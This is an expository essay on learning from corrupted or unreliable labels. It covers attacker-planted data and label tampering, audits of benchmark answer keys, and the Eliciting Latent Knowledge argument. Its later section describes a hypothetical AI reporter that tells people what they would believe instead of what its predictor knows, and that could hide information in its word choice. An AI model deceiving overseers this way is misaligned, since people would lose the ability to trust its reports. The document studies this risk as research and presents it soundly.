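Suppose a pool of measurements has two equal clusters, one around 0 and one around 10, and the user wants the average of the genuine data. The genuine data may lie around 0, with an attacker having copied their shape and added 10, or they may lie around 10, with the fakes around 0. Both cases produce the same pool, so any method gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one. More data from the same source would show the two clusters more clearly, but not which one is genuine. If the genuine fraction α is 0.1, the attacker can plant nine imitations alongside the genuine cluster.

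When a method can't tell whether the answer is 0 or 10, it can still return both. *List-decodable learning* produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate to within a stated error. If α is the fraction of examples that are genuine, the natural length of the list is about 1/α, because a fake cluster needs roughly as many examples as the genuine one to be mistaken for it. One verified measurement near 10 is then enough to choose 10 from the list.

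Charikar and colleagues show that the two problems are nearly equivalent. Given a list of T candidates, on the order of log T verified examples should be enough to choose one. Conversely, a method that needs m verified examples can produce a list of candidates without any. The user draws m pool examples at random, runs the method as if they were verified, and repeats with new draws. All m are genuine with probability α^m, so after about (1/α)^m runs, at least one answer probably used only genuine examples. With α = 0.1 and m = 3, that takes about 1,000 runs.

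### The main guarantee

The central theorem covers models with a convex loss, such as averages, linear regression and logistic regression. It assumes that the best parameters lie within a distance r of the origin and that the gradients of the genuine examples do not vary too much. Their variation, S, is the root-mean-square spread of these gradients around their mean, in the direction and at the parameter values where it is largest. The attacker cannot influence S because it depends only on genuine examples.

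The algorithm sets weights on the pool without using any trusted labels:

1. Give every pool example its own copy of the parameters and fit each copy to that one example, with a penalty on the size of the ellipse that contains all the copies.
2. For each example, look for an average of many other copies (at least αn/2) that fits it nearly as well as its own copy does. If there is none, reduce the example's weight.
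3. Repeat until the ellipse is small enough.

A genuine example has many others like it, so it passes the second step more easily than an outlier does. Charikar and colleagues prove that the average weight of the genuine examples falls at most half as fast as the average weight of the whole pool. The pool's average can fall by at most one, so the genuine examples keep at least half their weight.

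The final ellipse contains parameters with an expected loss at most 18Sr/√α above the minimum. It is also small, since its squared half-axes sum to at most 6r²/α, compared with dr² for the original ball in d dimensions. With α = 0.1 and d = 1,000, the sum falls from 1,000r² to at most 60r². For some losses that depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs, one verified example is then enough to find good parameters with high probability.

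If the loss is also strongly convex, the method can return a list of candidate answers. For estimating an average, the list has of order 1/α candidates, and the best is within about σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true average, where σ limits the spread of the genuine data in any direction. With α = 0.1, this distance is 5.5σ, ignoring a constant factor. By comparison, a single genuine example in 1,000 dimensions is typically about 32σ from the average, and getting within 5.5σ by averaging verified examples alone would take about 33 of them.

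Higher accuracy requires more verified examples. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) data with unknown correlations, Charikar and colleagues prove that the minimum number needed grows with the number of dimensions. With α = 0.1 and equal spread in 100 dimensions, any method needs at least 30 verified examples to get within 0.32σ at least half the time, however large the pool.

The guarantee is too loose to be much use for classification. If S and r both equal 1 and α is 0.1, the bound on the extra logistic loss is 57. A model that always gives both classes a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Charikar and colleagues call the bound essentially vacuous in this case.

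### Crowds in which most people are wrong

Much stronger results are possible when each source supplies several answers, because the pattern of answers is also informative. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) considers evaluators who each answer yes or no about ten randomly chosen items. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten items. If more than one evaluator in 1,024 is reliable and makes no mistakes, the set of true answers appears more often than 1 time in 1,024 among the people who judged those ten items. Not every set can be that common, so at least one is too rare to be the true one. Ruling out one set for every group of ten items leaves only a few substantially different answers for the whole collection, and the trusted items can be used to choose between them.

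Getting 90% of the items right with 95% confidence takes about 260 trusted items, ignoring a constant factor, regardless of the size of the collection. If reliable evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, their share has to exceed 1 in 357 instead of 1 in 1,024. At or below the threshold, the other evaluators can make all 1,024 sets equally common, and the pool then contains no information. However, there must be enough evaluators for many people to judge each possible group of ten, which for 100 items means roughly 10²⁰ people.

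Fewer people suffice if the user can choose who labels what. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2021) train classifiers on labels from a crowd in which, for example, 80% of workers are malicious and the rest are wrong at most 1% of the time on any input. A wrong label can then get at most 80.2% of the votes, so when more workers than that agree, they are right. When fewer agree, the user asks for the trusted label and dismisses everyone who got it wrong, which is at least 19.8% of the crowd. In an idealized version with a very large crowd and a threshold recalculated as the crowd's make-up changes, four such checks raise the share of honest workers from 20% to at least 87%.

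The proof needs only a constant number of trusted labels, but it requires the honest workers to be very accurate. Their error rate must be below a sixteenth of their share of the crowd, a limit of 1.25% here, on hard inputs as well as easy ones.

### Choosing among ten candidates

The last step, picking from a list, needs no assumption about how the candidates arose. Suppose a user has ten classifiers, and the best is 20 percentage points more accurate than any other. It wins if every measured accuracy is within 10 points of the true one. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one measurement on m trusted labels misses by more than that to 2exp(−2m × 0.1²). For ten classifiers the total risk is at most ten times as large, and it falls to 5% when

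m = log(2 × 10 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 300

The figure of 300 labels is cautious, because about 60 would be enough if the best classifier were 90% accurate, the other nine were 70% accurate, and their mistakes were independent. Even without assuming a gap between the best classifier and the rest, 300 labels guarantee with 95% confidence that the chosen classifier's accuracy is within 20 percentage points of the best.

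If 20% of the trusted labels are wrong at random and there are two classes, a classifier with accuracy a agrees with a fraction 0.2 + 0.6a of the labels, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12. Measurements must now be accurate to within 6 points, which takes about 830 labels. The order of the candidates stays the same on average. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, identifies this as the reason that learning from randomly mislabelled data works at all. As with the trusted gradient, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the trusted error rate. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the minimum amount of data a learner needs under random label noise includes the same factor, even if the learner can use quantum examples. With ten classes and uniform errors, fewer labels are needed,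 about 500.

An attacker who chooses which labels to change does more harm than random errors do. The most damaging labels to change are those where the best classifier is right and its rival is wrong, because each flip makes the best classifier appear wrong and its rival appear right. Changing 10% of the labels therefore closes a 20-point gap in accuracy.

| Wrong trusted labels | Remaining gap | Labels needed |
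|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| 20%, random | 0.12 | 830 |
| 40%, random | 0.04 | 7,500 |
| 5%, chosen by an attacker | 0.10 | 1,200 |
| 9%, chosen by an attacker | 0.02 | 30,000 |
| 10%, chosen by an attacker | 0 | No number is enough |

If the attacker changes more than 10% of the labels, a larger trusted set makes matters worse. At 12%, a classifier with 90% accuracy appears to have 78%, and one with 70% accuracy appears to have 82%. The better classifier may still score higher by chance when there are few labels, but this becomes very unlikely when there are many.

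Two bounds express the difference. Let T be the number of candidates, δ the accepted risk, q the share of labels that the attacker changes, and s = √(log(2T/δ) / 2m) the sampling error. The chosen candidate falls short of the best by at most

2s / (1 − 2ε) with random errors, and 2s + 2q with tampering.

As m grows, s and the first bound go to zero. The second bound never drops below 2q, so if an attacker controls 5% of the labels, the user may end up with a classifier 10 percentage points worse than the best one, no matter how many labels there are.

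Honest labelling mistakes can set the same floor when a candidate classifier makes them too. If front-on trucks make up 12% of the trusted set, and the annotators and the weaker classifier call them all automobiles while the better classifier gets them right, the measured accuracies are again 78% and 82%.

The attacker's limit also depends on the kind of access they have. The figures below are for the same 20-point gap, and the first figure assumes that the better classifier is correct on every example the other gets right.

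| What the attacker can do | Share of the trusted set that closes the gap |
|---|---|
| Falsify labels on examples picked by chance | 50% |
| Replace whole examples picked by chance | 16.7% |
| Choose which examples to alter | 10% |

The last two figures match general limits on learning. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) show that the lowest error a fixed rule can guarantee is q/(1 − q) when chance picks the corrupted examples and 2q when the attacker picks them. Setting each expression equal to 0.2 and solving for q gives the corresponding share in the table. An annotator who receives a random batch is therefore less dangerous than someone who can edit the finished file.

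All these calculations require that nobody used the trusted labels to build the candidates. Setting aside part of one dataset to choose among the candidates may not be enough. Blanc and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees all the data before corrupting it can coordinate the corruptions in the training and test parts. They prove that a more careful procedure still works.

### A short list or thousands of weights

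The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the same gap and confidence, 1,000 candidates take about 530 correct labels and a million take about 875. But deciding separately whether to keep each of 2,000 pool examples means choosing among 2²⁰⁰⁰ candidates, for which the formula gives about 69,500 trusted labels, or roughly 35 per pool example. As with the selection bound for weightings, fewer may be enough in practice.

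Selection also limits the effect of one bad label. With m trusted examples, each can change a candidate's measured accuracy by at most 1/m, whereas in reweighting, an uncapped gradient from one bad example can count as much as ten from clean examples.

Gradient-based weighting can still find a better model than selection, as it did on the handwritten digits, so it makes sense to combine the two. A user could run several corrections with part of the trusted set, then use the rest to choose among the corrected models and the uncorrected one.

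### More accurate lists and data of mixed reliability

In earlier work, even the best candidate on a list was inaccurate when α was small. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) showed in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* that a longer list can make this error as small as the user likes when estimating the mean of Gaussian data with a standard deviation of one in every direction. For an error of e, the list needs about exp(log²(1/α)/e²) candidates, up to a constant in the exponent, regardless of the number of dimensions. This is consistent with the lower limit of Charikar and colleagues, which applies when the spread of the data is unknown.

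With α = 0.25 and constants ignored, reaching an error of 1 takes about 7 candidates, and reaching 0.5 takes about 2,200. Choosing among the 2,200 takes about 31 trusted examples. Reaching the same error by averaging trusted examples alone would take about 4 per dimension, so using the pool takes fewer trusted examples once there are more than about eight dimensions. But the algorithm also needs a pool whose size grows exponentially with the number of candidates, and for 2,200 candidates that size has more than 900 digits.

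Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, ask how to combine sources when the user knows roughly how often each is corrupted. They find that a simple rule is close to optimal in low dimensions: pick a cut-off t, discard every example more likely than that to be corrupt, and treat the rest alike. For an average in d dimensions, the squared error is then of order

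d / N(t) + t²

where N(t) is the number of examples kept. The first term is sampling error, which more data reduces, and the second is a floor.

With 100 trusted examples, 10,000 pool examples and one dimension, the trusted set alone gives an error of 0.01. Adding the pool lowers the error to 0.0026 if 5% of the pool is corrupted but raises it to 0.04 if 20% is, so the pool is worth using only when corruption is below about 10%. With 50 dimensions, the trusted set alone gives an error of 0.5, and even a pool with 20% corruption is worth using. These figures assume worst-case corruption. Pools with 40% random label errors were useful in many of the image experiments, because random errors largely cancel.

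Chaudhuri and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data and left open the best error rate for the semi-verified case. None of these methods for extracting a list or an estimate from a corrupt pool has a guarantee that covers deep networks, whose losses are not convex. The calculation for choosing among candidates does cover them, because it only counts mistakes. But it requires many labels when the networks are similar in quality. Telling ten of them apart at a gap of 5 points takes about 4,800 correct labels. It also guarantees nothing about the list itself. If all ten networks have learned to label front-on trucks as automobiles, correct trusted labels can expose the mistake, but there is no network on the list that avoids it.

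## How reliable expert labels are on very hard tasks

The guarantees for choosing among candidates hold only if the trusted labels are right, or wrong at a limited rate. An employee can supply such labels for photographs of trucks, but mistakes are more common and harder to find when a question takes a specialist hours to answer. Much of the evidence comes from audits of *benchmarks*, the question sets that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark's answer key is a set of gold labels, and popular benchmarks are checked unusually closely.

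Even ordinary test sets contain errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten widely used ones and found that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The true rate may be higher because people checked only the labels that an algorithm had flagged as likely errors. Correcting the errors did not change how the models ranked. Random errors at this rate would do little harm in a trusted set.

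### Answer keys written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. In 2025 FutureHouse, a developer of AI tools for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions against the published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. When the exam was compiled, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full.

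Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the entire exam. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided.

Some revisions changed only the explanation, so these counts do not mean that 73% of the answers were wrong. Changes in model scores give a better estimate of how many questions had a problem in the wording or answer. On the text-only questions where either had changed, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38.0 percentage points. On all the text-only questions, it rose by 10.0 points. If the questions with a changed wording or answer account for the whole increase, they make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation gives 26%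 for four of the other six models in the comparison, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. About a quarter of the questions therefore needed a change to the wording or answer, and some of the undecided ones probably do too.

The gain in accuracy may be overstated, because models helped to check the questions and propose repairs, and the experts may have found it easier to approve an answer that several models had reached. The 26% estimate doesn't depend on this, since any such bias would raise both gains in the same proportion.

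The faults varied with the subject. Among the questions that the reviewers did not clear at first, 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers were wrong, and only 3 or 4% were undecided. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers could not settle roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers. This difference comes partly from their procedure, because they attempted repairs only in subjects where independent experts could confirm the result, and generally left engineering and the humanities undecided. They did attempt repairs in physics, but most of the uncleared physics answers stayed undecided.

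The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses the new set in its main index and lists the original exam as a legacy test in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

Expert-written problems can contain errors even in mathematics, where a problem usually has one right answer. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, and 338 problems remain. The 42% counts problems with any error, so fewer may have had a wrong final answer. Having one right answer offers little protection against errors if another expert needs several days to confirm it.

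### Tests that reject correct programs

Programming benchmarks use automated tests as gold labels. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and its fix counts as correct if it passes tests the model cannot see. SWE-bench Verified has 500 such problems. To create it in 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 problems from an earlier collection. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem, and OpenAI then removed those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions.

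Many faults got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
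- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical routine, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 138 problems were not a random sample. If 59.4% of them were faulty, that is 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. The true figure could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362. An audit of problems that a model fails is also unlikely to find tests that accept a wrong fix.

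OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit that looked for both in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and two reviews of those tasks ran in parallel. In one, AI agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249, or 34.1%.

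The reviews differed most on tests that let an incomplete fix pass. Engineers named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so this estimate may be low as well.

### How selecting hard questions concentrates errors

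These rates are high partly because of how people select hard questions. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and keep only those on which a model's answer differs from the key. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly fails 190 of the 950 questions with a correct key. It also appears to fail the other 50, unless it makes the same mistake as the question's author. If it never does, the experts keep 240 questions, and 21% of them have a wrong key, up from 5% of the original set.

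A stronger model makes this worse. If it answers 95% of the good questions correctly, only 47 or 48 of them remain with the 50 bad ones, so more than half of the remaining answer key is wrong. The audit of SWE-bench Verified used this effect deliberately by examining problems that a strong model kept failing. Someone who fills a trusted set with the examples that are hardest for a model may concentrate bad labels in it by accident.

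### Judgments without an answer key

An expert can check a bug fix by running it, but many judgments can't be tested that way. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one such judgment, which of two AI safety research proposals is better. They had to treat human judgment as the truth, and because people often disagree, they looked for cases where researchers tend to agree.

An AI model wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Two proposals could form a test item if one researcher, called the anchor, felt strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The anchor's preference became the gold label. Baig and colleagues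 allowed each proposal to appear in at most ten pairs, which reduced the benchmark from 166 pairs to 92.

They estimated that an experienced researcher would match these labels 77% of the time. In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, so there was often no other researcher who had scored both. For these pairs, they randomly drew one score for each proposal from the researchers who had not discussed it with the anchor, and checked whether the anchor's choice had the higher score. For the other 18, they used the preferences of individual researchers from the other discussion group. Seven pairs ended in ties, so the estimate uses the other 85. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, researchers agreed with the label 83% of the time.

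The 77% figure covers only pairs selected for being clear. Before discussion, and with preferences at every confidence level included, researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With strong confidence and discussion, agreement on proposals for the same question reached 68%, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. The result also depends on which pairs were removed to limit repetition, and the estimate ranged from 70% to 82% when those pairs were chosen at random.

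Three of the ten researchers supplied most of the labels. They were the anchors for 79 of the 92 pairs, and one of them was the anchor for 38. A model trained to match these labels would mostly learn those three researchers' preferences. All ten researchers came from two organizations, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between people with different backgrounds.

The labellers in *TASTE* also worked quickly. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that they had only about ten minutes per proposal, which matches the schedule of 90 minutes of scoring and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. More time would probably reduce misreadings, but not differences of opinion.

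Agreement is also different from accuracy. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.77 gives p = 0.87. Under these assumptions, a judge who was always right would match only 87% of the gold labels, because the other 13% are wrong.

The equation has a second solution, p = 0.13, because researchers who usually preferred the worse proposal would agree with each other just as often as researchers who usually preferred the better one. It seems unlikely that researchers would usually prefer the worse proposal across a whole benchmark, but they could do so for one kind of proposal, such as those built on a method the whole field overrates. Checking this would require carrying out the proposed research and comparing the results.

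### Slips, disagreements and blind spots

A gold label can be wrong because of a slip, which the expert would correct on a second look. In one chemistry question from Humanity's Last Exam, for example, wrong molecular masses made the problem impossible to solve, and correcting them fixed it. Other labels depend on whom the user asked, because competent people with the same information still reach different answers. A label can also be wrong because of a *blind spot*, an error that none of the available experts can see.

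Baig and colleagues estimated how often researchers disagreed because of slips and how often because of real differences in judgement. They recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause, so the shares are approximate.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
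| The text was confusing, or it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 11% |
| They had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work | 23% |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

Discussion can settle most of the disagreements in the first two rows, which make up about a quarter of the total. Different expectations and priorities account for 44%, and these disagreements can persist however long people discuss them. The table cannot include blind spots because they do not cause disagreement.

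It can be hard to tell a labelling mistake from a real disagreement. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the second model accepts a word if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because graphics processors can produce tiny numerical differences between the two runs. Zhai and colleagues classed this as an error and changed the answer to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. But an engineer who measures acceptance on real hardware could defend the original answer. The disagreement seems to be about what the question means, so clarifying the question would be better than changing the answer.

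How unreliable expert labels affect a correction that uses them depends on the cause. Random slips weaken the trusted signal. When experts really disagree, the correction is tied to one expert's opinion. An expert's blind spot can reverse the signal for every pool example of the same kind.

### Why agreement cannot rule out a blind spot

Asking several experts reduces label errors from individual slips. Suppose all experts give the same wrong answer to 5% of yes-or-no questions, and each independently slips on 10% of the rest. A user can take the majority answer, or keep only the questions on which every expert agrees.

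| Experts per question | Wrong majority labels | Questions with a unanimous label | Wrong unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 100% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 74% | 6.9% |
| 11 | 5.0% | 35% | 14.4% |

With more experts, the majority vote corrects almost all the slips, and the error rate falls towards 5%. It can't fall below that, because every additional expert has the same blind spots.

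Requiring many experts to agree unanimously makes matters worse. With 11 experts, at least one errs on about two thirds of the ordinary questions, so those questions are dropped. The blind spots all remain because no expert dissents on them, and their share rises from 5% of the original questions to 14.4% of those kept.

When most experts make the same mistake, it can't be detected from the labels, as when every annotator calls a front-on truck an automobile. The experts may also be just as confident as they are on the easiest questions. The filters used for *TASTE* therefore protect against careless or uncertain judgments, but they would miss a confident mistake that most of the researchers share.

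SWE-bench Verified shows how errors can survive independent review. Three engineers had reviewed every problem in the set, yet 82 problems later turned out to be faulty. Engineers in a second audit were able to see the faults, but they had a clue that the first reviewers lacked, because a strong model had repeatedly failed the same problems. The second audit also used at least twice as many engineers per problem, so more careful checking may explain part of the improvement.

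### Evidence from outside the group of experts

Exposing experts' blind spots requires information that does not depend on their judgment, such as a test of the program, a computer-checked proof or an experimental result. A judge with different weaknesses can also help, and audits now often use AI models for this.

A model's confidence can help identify faulty questions. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with defective wording, the average confidence of every model they tested rose by between 2 and 11 percentage points. They also measured calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers match the answer key. On the questions whose wording or answer they had changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Under the old key, the model had often been confident in answers counted as wrong. A confident answer that contradicts the key is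 therefore a good reason to recheck the key, although models can also be confidently wrong.

A model's agreement with the answer key is weaker evidence that the key is correct, because the model may have seen the key. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One required an edit_only parameter that the description did not clearly call for. The model's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and the software version that introduced it, so the model had apparently memorized the published change. A model used to check tests could confirm a faulty test as readily as a sound one if it had memorized the fix. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

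Models also learn from text that experts wrote, so they may share some of the experts' blind spots. An audit that starts from disagreements between models and the answer key will miss any question where both give the same wrong answer. Randomly checking questions where they agree would give some protection, if the checker can establish the answer independently.

Models are a less useful check on judgments that have no answer key. In the August 2026 tests, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the gold labels for research proposals 60% of the time, and the others did little or no better than chance. Part of the problem was that the models gave too much weight to how well the proposals answered the original question, although the instructions asked them to ignore this and judge the proposals on their merits. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on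 the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question rose by 17 percentage points.

This bias explains some of the gap between the models and the researchers. The remaining differences are not necessarily all model errors. If the researchers share a blind spot, a model that avoids it disagrees with the gold label and gets a lower score.

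## Correcting with human labels that are wrong in systematic ways

Systematic errors in the trusted labels do the most harm when the weakly labelled pool contains the same errors, since the trusted labels then cannot correct them. This can happen because the people who supply the trusted labels often learned from the same textbooks, or follow the same guidelines, as the people who labelled the pool.

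### When weak and trusted labels share mistakes

In a task with two classes, suppose that 80% of the weak labels and 90% of the trusted labels are right. The user does not know these figures and judges the weak labels by how often they agree with the trusted ones. Let s be the share of questions on which both labels are wrong. Only the weak label is wrong on a share 0.2 − s, and only the trusted label on a share 0.1 − s, so

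agreement = 1 − (0.2 − s) − (0.1 − s) = 0.7 + 2s

| How the errors overlap | Both labels wrong (s) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 0% | 70% |
| Independent errors | 2% | 74% |
| Half of the trusted errors repeat a weak one | 5% | 80% |
| Every trusted error repeats a weak one | 10% | 90% |

The weak labels are 80% accurate in every row. Their agreement with the trusted labels understates that accuracy by six percentage points when the two sets of errors are independent, and overstates it by ten points when the weak labels share all of the trusted labels' errors. Agreement overstates accuracy whenever the weak labels share more than half of those errors.

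Twenty percent of the weak labels are wrong. With full overlap, half of these wrong labels differ from a correct trusted label, and a good correction removes them. The other half match a wrong trusted label, so the correction keeps them and may increase their weight.

When trusted labels are wrong in a systematic way, accuracy on the trusted set rewards models for repeating the human mistake. Suppose 10% of the trusted labels are wrong, all on one recognizable kind of question. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, while one that makes only the human mistake scores 100%. A model that makes the human mistake and also gets another 5% of the questions wrong scores 95%, which beats the perfect model even though its true error rate is 15%. Random errors in 10% of the labels would also limit a perfect model to 90%, but they have no pattern to learn, so no model could expect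 to score higher on new questions.

### Why a model may learn to predict the human answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops this problem into an argument about AI systems that know more than the people who train them. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor takes a video of the room and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. If a thief is going to take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, a good predictor will predict a normal-looking video. To do so, it has to represent the theft somewhere in its internal state.

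A second part, the reporter, reads that internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The developers train it on answers that people give after seeing the video and the actions. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Each training label records what a person believes, which may differ from what happened.
2. At least two kinds of reporter could fit these labels. A *direct translator* finds the relevant facts in the predictor's internal state and reports them. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.
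3. When people are right, both give the same answer and have the same loss.
4. When people make a predictable mistake, the human simulator matches the label and the direct translator does not. The simulator therefore fits the labels at least as well, and better as soon as there is one such mistake.
5. When a plan is too complicated for people to follow, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever it looks safe. People have no reliable labels for these cases, so training never corrects it.

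Steps 3 and 4 also apply when correcting with a trusted set. Pool weights that produce a human simulator give a meta-objective at least as low as those that produce an honest model.

The argument is about how well each reporter fits and doesn't settle which one training would find. If both fit equally well, which one it finds depends on the training method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others. Much of the debate is about whether this bias favours the truthful reporter.

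### Is the truth simpler to learn?

The most natural reply is to penalise complexity, since honest reporting should be simpler than simulating a human. A human simulator needs a full model of how people reason, while a direct translator only needs a way to identify each human concept in the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues object that the simulator's complexity depends only on people, while the translator's grows with the predictor. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The observers see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects that move and collide, while the predictor tracks every cell. To say where an object is, the translator must store its exact pattern of cells, so doubling the number of cells in the pattern doubles what it must store. The simulator needs only the rules by which objects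 behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a simulator of the observers is simpler than a truthful translator.

A predictor that has learned a lot about people makes this worse, because the simulator may be able to reuse that knowledge.

A model that reports the truth (a translator) may be simpler than one that predicts human answers (a simulator), but this advantage is fixed, while the penalty for disagreeing with wrong labels grows with their number. Suppose training minimizes the length of the model in bits plus the bits needed to encode the labels. Let the translator be 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator, and let people give predictable wrong answers to 5% of the questions. The translator cannot predict these errors, so it does best by giving the true answer a probability of 95%, which requires an average of 0.29 bits per label. The simulator predicts every label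 and needs almost no bits to encode them, so its total is smaller after about 3,500 labels. If only 0.1% of the answers are wrong, this takes about 88,000 labels. A larger trusted set with the same systematic errors therefore makes the model more likely to copy human answers.

Penalizing computing time may work better than penalizing complexity. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the translator can look up the result, while the simulator has to do the human reasoning from scratch. The penalty fails if the human reasoning needed for the training questions takes little enough computation. Christiano and colleagues consider this one of the more promising approaches, provided that someone can find training questions on which simulating people takes a lot of computation.

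Another reply is to improve the labels, which rules out some bad reporters but not all. A person who secretly planned the tampering could label it correctly, and a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would then get that label wrong. A reporter that imitates a very careful observer, one who checks for every trick a person could think of, would still fit these labels and would fail only on tricks that no person understands. Giving people AI assistants moves this limit but does not remove it.

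The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote the report, later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One family rewards the reporter if its answers help a second AI do a task, since true answers should be more useful than guesses about human beliefs, but a dishonest reporter could earn the reward by hiding information in its choice of words. Another family requires similar answers in similar situations, but the predictor's internal state may change only slightly when the world changes a lot, just as adding "not" to a sentence changes one word but reverses the meaning.

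The researchers reject a method if it fails in any situation they consider plausible, however rare, so these counterexamples do not show that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case.

### What weak-to-strong experiments measure

The main experiments on learning from a weaker supervisor give some evidence about copying. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model:

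1. Fine-tune the small model on correct answers, and let it label new questions.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to show what it could achieve.

They measure success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(accuracy after weak labels − accuracy of the small model) / (accuracy after correct labels − accuracy of the small model)

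The share of the performance gap recovered is 0 if the large model is no better than its supervisor, and 1 if the errors in the weak labels did no harm. On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. When the supervisor and the large model differed most in size, adding a loss term that rewards the large model for trusting its own confident answers raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10%.

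This procedure uses answer keys to train the supervisor, train the comparison model and score the result. The experiments therefore test whether a strong model can avoid a weak model's mistakes when the researchers know the correct answers, but not what happens when the people who wrote the key make the same mistakes as the supervisor. The task with chatbot replies comes closest to testing this, since its key consists of human preferences. In that task, a bias that the raters share counts as correct, and a model that avoids it scores lower.

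In a further experiment that is more informative about shared mistakes, Burns and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for science questions. The weak supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. The student was hardly better than its supervisor. When the researchers replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the student was far more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the reproducible ones, the student removed the random errors and reached about the supervisor's original accuracy.

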